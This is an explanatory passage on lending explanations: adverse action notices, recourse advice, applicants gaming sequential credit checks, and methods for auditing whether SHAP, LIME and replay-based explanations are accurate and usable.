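Whether a person has recourse depends on which actions the lender considers. Suppose Dana's other debts cost $2,200 a month instead of $2,060. They alone would be 44% of her income, so paying off her cards would not get her under 43%. If she could not earn more either, she would have no recourse until one of the other debts ended. An honest notice would tell her that paying off the cards won't be enough, and that she could apply again when, for example, her car loan ends in fourteen months. Otherwise, she might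 spend $8,000 paying off the cards and be refused again.

An exact search can justify telling someone that nothing they can change would help, because it proves that no allowed change works. A heuristic search cannot, because it may have missed a change that works. Arunkumar did not test whether language models include this statement when it applies, so a lender that uses one to write its notices should not assume that it will.

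### Gaming and the case for telling people less

Detailed advice also helps people who want approval without becoming better risks. Dana could borrow $7,180 from a relative, pay off her cards, get the loan and then run the cards up again to repay the relative. Her application would look the same as if she had saved the money.

Pipelines can be easier to game than single models, because an applicant may not have to satisfy every step at once. In *Sequential Strategic Screening*, Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2023) prove that passing several tests one after another never requires more total change than passing them all at the same time, and can require far less. In their example, an applicant starts at (0, 0). The first test requires 4x₂ − 3x₁ ≥ 1 and the second requires x₁ ≥ 1. The nearest point that satisfies both is (1, 1), at a distance of about 1.41. But with what Cohen and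 colleagues call a zig-zag strategy, the applicant can move up to (0, 0.25) to pass the first test, then across to (1, 0.25) to pass the second, for a total distance of 1.25. The final point would fail the first test.

Suppose Dana had $5,000 in savings, and her lender required applicants to have that much but checked it a week after the debt-to-income ratio. She could use the savings to pay down her cards, pass the 43% rule, then draw $5,000 from the cards back into her savings account and pass the second check. If the lender checked both on the same day, she would need $10,000. Cohen and colleagues assume that applicants know every test exactly and that their changes improve nothing real, which makes the threat look worse than it usually is. In this case, the lender can fix the problem by checking savings and debt at the same time, whether or not it publishes its limits.

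Gaming may also stop being the easier option in the long run. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) models a person who moves up and down a series of levels, with a test at each one that can pass them, fail them or give no verdict. Gaming takes less effort per attempt than genuine improvement, but the person has to repeat it at every test, whereas part of any improvement carries over to the next. If each level is only slightly harder than the last, genuine improvement can be the better choice over time. Under badly designed tests, completely unqualified people can reach very high levels. The model fits careers and repeated borrowing better than a single loan, after which the borrower may never return.

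Lenders that worry about gaming could restrict only the advice in their explanations. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2021), in *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, propose recommending only actions that improve the real outcome as well as the prediction, and giving a full account of the model to anyone who requests it to audit or contest the decision. They acknowledge that choosing these actions requires knowing what causes the outcome, which lenders often don't. An applicant could also request the full account and use it to game the system.

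The risk depends on what the lender discloses. Arunkumar notes that telling someone every reason why a computer system denied them access can help an attacker probe it. With benefits, the greater harm comes from withholding reasons, because a person who learns only one of three may fix it, apply again, be refused again and lose months of support. Consumer loans seem closer to benefits, at least for facts that the lender can verify. It can check Dana's income against her pay slips and ask for several months of card statements, so publishing the 43% limit does little to help applicants cheat. Disclosing its fraud checks is riskier, since they work partly because applicants don't know what triggers them.

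## Checking that the explanation is true and useful

Before Dana's lender sends its reasons and advice, somebody should test both. US law requires accurate reasons but does not prescribe a test of accuracy. Blattner and Spiess (2023) point out in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* that the CFPB's 2022 circular told lenders to validate any method that only approximates a complex model. The agency has since withdrawn that circular and, according to Shanklin and colleagues, the 2023 circular on sample forms.

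A reviewer can run four checks in this order: replay the decision, change the cited facts, run the advice through every step of the chain, and compare attribution methods. Replaying comes first because testing the reasons for a decision is pointless if the lender cannot reproduce it.

### Replaying the decision

The reviewer draws a random sample of refusals, reruns each one from its record and compares the intermediate scores, the step that led to the refusal and the final verdict with the originals. These should match in every case. If a person made the decision, the replay can only confirm that the file should have reached that person. If a language model took part, the reviewer has to run it many times and compare how often each answer comes up.

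If a share p of the lender's refusals would fail to replay, the chance of finding no failures in a random sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1% and a sample of 300:

```
0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049
```

If a reviewer replays 300 cases and finds no mismatches, the lender's failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, because a lender with a rate of 1% or more would have less than a 5% chance of a clean sample. A single mismatch raises that limit to about 1.6%, and a reviewer who wanted to allow for one would need 473 cases to keep the limit under 1%. The reviewer should fix the sample size in advance, because extending a sample until it passes makes the test too lenient.

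The 1% limit applies to refusals as a whole. If only 20 of the 300 came from a fraud check, finding no failures among those 20 rules out only failure rates above about 14% at that step. A lender that wants the same assurance about every step needs about 300 refusals from each.

The typical failure is that somebody changed a limit without giving it a new version number. A reviewer who compares only final verdicts can miss this. If the lender has overwritten its 43% limit with 50%, a replay still refuses Dana, but because of her score instead of the limit.

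Replay also cannot detect a wrong input, such as the misread pay slip, so the reviewer should compare the recorded inputs with the original documents and count any input errors separately.

### Changing the cited facts

For each refusal, the reviewer edits the recorded file in two ways and reruns the step that refused:

- Replace the cited facts with those of an approved applicant and leave the rest alone. The step should now let the application through.
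- Keep the cited facts and replace all the others. The step should still refuse.

The table applies both edits to two possible notices for Dana, using the comfortably approved applicant with a debt-to-income ratio of 35%.

| Reasons on the notice | Cited facts replaced | All other facts replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio | Ratio 35%, so the 43% rule lets it through | Ratio 46%, so the rule refuses |
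| Bureau score, time in the job | Ratio 46%, so the rule refuses | Ratio 35%, so the rule lets it through |

The notice that cites the ratio passes both tests. The other notice fails both, even though the factors it cites, Dana's bureau score and short time in the job, did lower her lender score. The typical failure is to explain the model when a rule caused the refusal.

When a refusal is based on a score, changing the cited facts may not lift the applicant over the threshold. The test should instead be whether replacing them raises the score more than replacing the same number of other facts. In the version of Dana's case where the lender applies its score thresholds first, a notice might cite the ratio and the time in the job. Replacing her values for these with the averages of applicants who just pass adds 7.0 points, more than replacing any other pair. With the averages of all applicants,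 the same pair adds 8.0 points, but time in the job and card utilisation add 10.0. The reviewer must use the comparison group on which the lender based the notice, or a correct notice can fail the test.

The test must also be independent of the method that produced the reasons. Shanklin and colleagues prove that picking the factors with the largest Shapley values always maximises one faithfulness score. That score measures whether, over many combinations of factors, the estimated risk falls more when more of the cited factors are replaced. A lender that used it to check Shapley-based reasons would therefore get the maximum score every time.

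### The FinRegLab and Stanford evaluation

Blattner and Spiess ran similar tests on commercial tools in the best-known public evaluation of explanation software for lending. Working at Stanford with FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre, they used US credit bureau data from 2009 to 2017. They drew 3,000 credit card applicants whose estimated risk of default was above 10% and treated them as refused. Five companies and four open-source set-ups then listed the four facts that drove each refusal. The models being explained ranged from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of inputs.

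Blattner and Spiess tested whether the four facts were enough to explain a refusal by looking for the applicant most similar to the refused person on those facts. If the model accepted this "nearest neighbour", something else must have mattered. They also changed the four facts in the applicant's favour and measured how far the estimated risk fell. The table gives the averages for the complex models.

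| How the tool chose the four facts | Nearest neighbours the model accepted | Refused applicants approved after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Largest positive SHAP values | 4% | 13% |
| LIME | 28% | 3% |
| At random | 33% | 2% |

LIME did little better than chance on the complex models. It did much better on the logistic regression, where changing the four facts it picked got 16% of applicants approved, compared with 9% for the SHAP tools. Tools that ranked facts by the size of their SHAP values, ignoring the sign, also did poorly on complex models. These tools can list a fact that helped the applicant as a reason for the denial.

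Changing the four facts named by the best tool got only 15% of applicants approved under the complex models, because a model with hundreds of inputs gives each one little weight. Blattner and Spiess therefore compared the tools with facts picked at random instead of expecting approval.

The evaluation covered models alone, with no fixed rules or underwriters. The models used readily available algorithms and had not been repeatedly tested and revised, as lenders' own models are. The evaluation also did not test how facts are turned into the phrases on a notice, partly because the bureau required the team to hide the names of some inputs. The report dates from July 2023 and does not show which products work best today. Its more durable finding is that tools sold for the same legal purpose differed greatly in accuracy, and the differences grew as the models became more complex.

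### Running the advice through every step

The reviewer applies the exact recommended change to the recorded file, including side effects such as a smaller minimum card payment, and runs the result through every step under the current limits. Software can do this for every notice before the lender sends it, so there is no need to sample. Every case must end in approval, or in a referral if the advice promises only a referral. Advice usually fails this check because it satisfies only the step that refused the application, as when Dana is told to reach 43%.

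People also have to be able to follow the advice. Blattner and Spiess asked companies for changes that would get each refused applicant approved within a year, and compared the proposed changes with how much people's credit records had actually changed over a year.

| Model | Average changes proposed per applicant | Applicants approved after the changes | Proposed changes outside the range seen in the data |
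|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% | 27% |
| Simple neural network | 7 | 66% | 32% |
| XGBoost (many decision trees combined) | 62 | 36% | 25% |
| Large neural network | 137 | 27% | 43% |

For the logistic regression, one tool got every applicant approved with four changes each, but 52% of those changes were outside the observed range. For the large neural network, the most successful tool got 73% of applicants approved by proposing an average of 538 changes per person, too many for anyone to use as advice.

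Dana's lender can make the same comparison with its own records. If only one in fifty refused applicants with an $8,000 card balance paid off $7,180 within a year, the advice to do so is correct but nearly useless, and the lender should suggest a slower plan first. Whenever it changes a limit or a model, the lender should also recheck all the advice it sent in the past year and write to anyone whose advice no longer works.

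### Comparing attribution methods and baselines

For refusals based on a score, the reviewer takes a few hundred cases and recalculates the reasons with each method and comparison group that the lender could reasonably have chosen. The reviewer then reports how often the leading reason changes and how often any stated reason changes. Many tools use random sampling, so the reviewer should first run the lender's own method twice on the same cases to see how much the reasons change by chance.

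The law doesn't set a pass mark, since the commentary allows several methods. A lender could require the leading reason to stay the same in, say, 95% of repeat runs, and disclose a figure for the differences between methods to its managers and examiners. In a typical failure, the reason depends on a setting nobody chose deliberately, such as a tool's default comparison group.

#### Changing the baseline

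In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, choosing different passing applicants changed the leading reason for 32% of refusals. It changed from late payment to card use for 11% of refused applicants, and from card use to late payment for 5%. The median rank correlation between an applicant's two lists of factors was 0.67, where 1 would mean the same order.

The correct explanation of a prediction depends on whom the person is compared with, as Chen and colleagues illustrate with a model that predicts deaths. Compared with the general population, a 74-year-old man's risk depends mostly on his age and sex. Compared with other older men, his sex no longer matters, his age matters less and his physical activity matters much more.

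#### Changing the method

Blattner and Spiess counted how many of the four facts any two tools shared. On complex models, tools that used the largest positive SHAP values shared 1.8 of the four on average, and LIME-based tools shared 0.3. Grouping related facts, as lenders do on notices, raised these figures to about 2.3 and 1.5. On the logistic regression, the same SHAP tools shared 2.4 even without grouping.

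Newer studies of credit data find similar gaps. For the credit-risk system in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, SHAP and LIME agreed on eight of the ten most important facts but not on their order, and LIME's top fact ranked eleventh under SHAP. *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) found that, on a German credit dataset, three versions of SHAP all picked the same top ten facts, and LIME picked six of them. A notice has room for about four reasons, so the order of the top ten matters as much as which facts are in it.

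The evidence on stability is mixed. The German credit comparison rated LIME the most stable of six methods, but *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) found both LIME and SHAP highly unstable for a neural network on banking and home-equity data, and left them out of its main analysis. The two studies used different models and measures, so a lender needs to test its own system. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) found that, for credit card defaults, the consistency of SHAP values between model runs depends on the variable's importance, so a lender should report stability separately for major and minor reasons.

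A tool's own quality score may not reveal that its attributions depend on how the data is represented. LIME reports how well its simple model fits the complex one around the applicant. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), grouping numbers into bands changed the attributions but hardly changed this score.

#### Changing the model

Explanations sometimes disagree because the models themselves differ. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction about the same case, across 20 datasets. In 76.8% of pairs, at least one of the three most important facts differed, and in 8.0% all three did. In one example, sex was among the top three facts for a logistic regression but not for XGBoost, so an audit of only the XGBoost model could miss it. If Dana's lender retrains its model, her next refusal could come with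 different reasons even though nothing about her has changed, and both notices could be accurate.

Agreement between methods is weak evidence that an explanation is true, because the methods can share a flaw. In the FinRegLab evaluation, however, the tools that did well on the fidelity tests also tended to agree with one another. The reviewer should therefore first discard any method that fails the test of changing the cited facts, then measure how much the rest disagree.

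### Whether readers can use the explanation

An accurate explanation can still be useless to the person who receives it. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues showed experts on European data protection law explanations of an invented bank's loan refusals. Of about thirty experts contacted, nine completed a questionnaire, answering as the bank's internal legal consultant, and six gave interviews of about half an hour. Each expert saw a chart of the model's most important facts overall, plus two of three explanations of the individual refusal: a SHAP chart, examples of profiles that would have got the loan, and a pair of rules.

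The experts generally found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete. They disliked the overall chart most, because it contained nothing about the customer. Several asked for basic facts such as the weight of each variable in the customer's own result. A small majority thought the examples of successful profiles would help a customer contest the refusal, but not check whether it was lawful and fair. The experts were split on the SHAP chart, and one thought customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation". Several wanted plain text instead of charts.

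In half of the cases, the model had wrongly classed the customer as high-risk, but this made no noticeable difference to the experts' answers. The study is too small to generalise from, and its participants were lawyers, not refused applicants. Still, lawyers are likely to be better at reading such explanations than most of the bank's customers.

There is less evidence about applicants themselves. PYMNTS's *63% of Cardholders Don't Understand Credit Limit Decisions* reports that a third of the 2,199 US cardholders surveyed thought at least one decision in the past three years was unfair, as did nearly 60% of those with poor credit. PYMNTS asked people whether they understood the decisions but did not test their understanding. In a survey by Freddie Mac (2022), the US mortgage company, people whose mortgage applications had failed most often reported trying to improve their credit score and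 reduce debt. Those who later got a mortgage were more likely to have been refused over missing paperwork or a property valuation, which may be quicker to fix than a poor credit record. The survey does not show whether the notice prompted any of these steps.

A lender can test its notices cheaply. It could give Dana's notice to thirty people with no lending experience and ask them why the lender refused her, which figures she should check, and what she should do next. If fewer than 27 answer correctly, the lender should rewrite the notice. It could also send two lawful versions to refused applicants at random and compare what each group does.

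### Outcomes worth tracking

Once notices go out, the lender's own data can show whether they work. Every measure below leaves something out.

| Measure | Use | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Share of refused applicants who fix the stated reason, reapply and get approved | Shows whether the reasons lead anywhere | People who give up never reapply, and some approvals come from looser limits |
| Share of reapplicants refused over a problem already in their first record | Shows how often a notice left out a later obstacle | Obstacles that stopped people from reapplying |
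| Share of refusals reversed on appeal, by step | Points to steps that make mistakes | Mistakes that applicants cannot see |
| Share of disputed facts that the lender corrects, by source | Points to poor data suppliers or extraction errors | Errors in figures that the notice omitted |
| Share of applications withdrawn or left incomplete, by step | Counts people who leave before a refusal | Why they left, which may be a better offer elsewhere |

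The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison. Suppose a lender sends two versions of a refusal notice, each to a different group of 1,000 applicants. After the first, 200 people reapply and 90 get a loan. After the second, 60 reapply and 40 get a loan. The second notice has the higher success rate among reapplicants, 67% against 45%, but only 4% of everyone who received it got a loan, against 9% for the first. The lender should report both rates and phone a random sample of the people who did not reapply.

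Freddie Mac's survey has a related problem, because its "non-approved" group combines people who were refused again, people still waiting for an answer and people who may never have reapplied. A lender should separate these groups and report results by the reason given for refusal, since missing documents and a poor credit record take very different amounts of time to fix.

Counting only refusals also misses applicants who end up without a loan for other reasons. Meehan and Park (2025), in *Racial Disparities in the Mortgage Application Process*, studied more than 37 million US applications from 2018 to 2024 and separated four ways an application can end without a loan: the applicant leaves it incomplete, withdraws it, is refused, or turns down an approved loan. If Dana's lender started asking for three more documents, refusals might fall only because more people abandoned their applications.

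Appeals reveal more errors in the steps that applicants can check. Suppose 1,000 people are refused under the 43% rule, of whom 50 appeal and 20 win, and another 1,000 are refused because of their scores, of whom 5 appeal and 1 wins. Appeals reverse 2% of the first group's refusals and 0.1% of the second's, so the scoring step appears to make one-twentieth as many errors. But Dana can compare an income figure with her pay slip, and she cannot check a score of 655. To compare the steps fairly, the lender has to check the facts behind a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed.

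Bank examiners have suggested simpler controls, including documenting the reasons for each denial, testing updates to disclosure software, training underwriters to record their reasons, and having a second person review every adverse action notice (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2025). The second reviewer can catch a missing score or a vague phrase from the notice alone, but also needs the decision record to catch a false reason.
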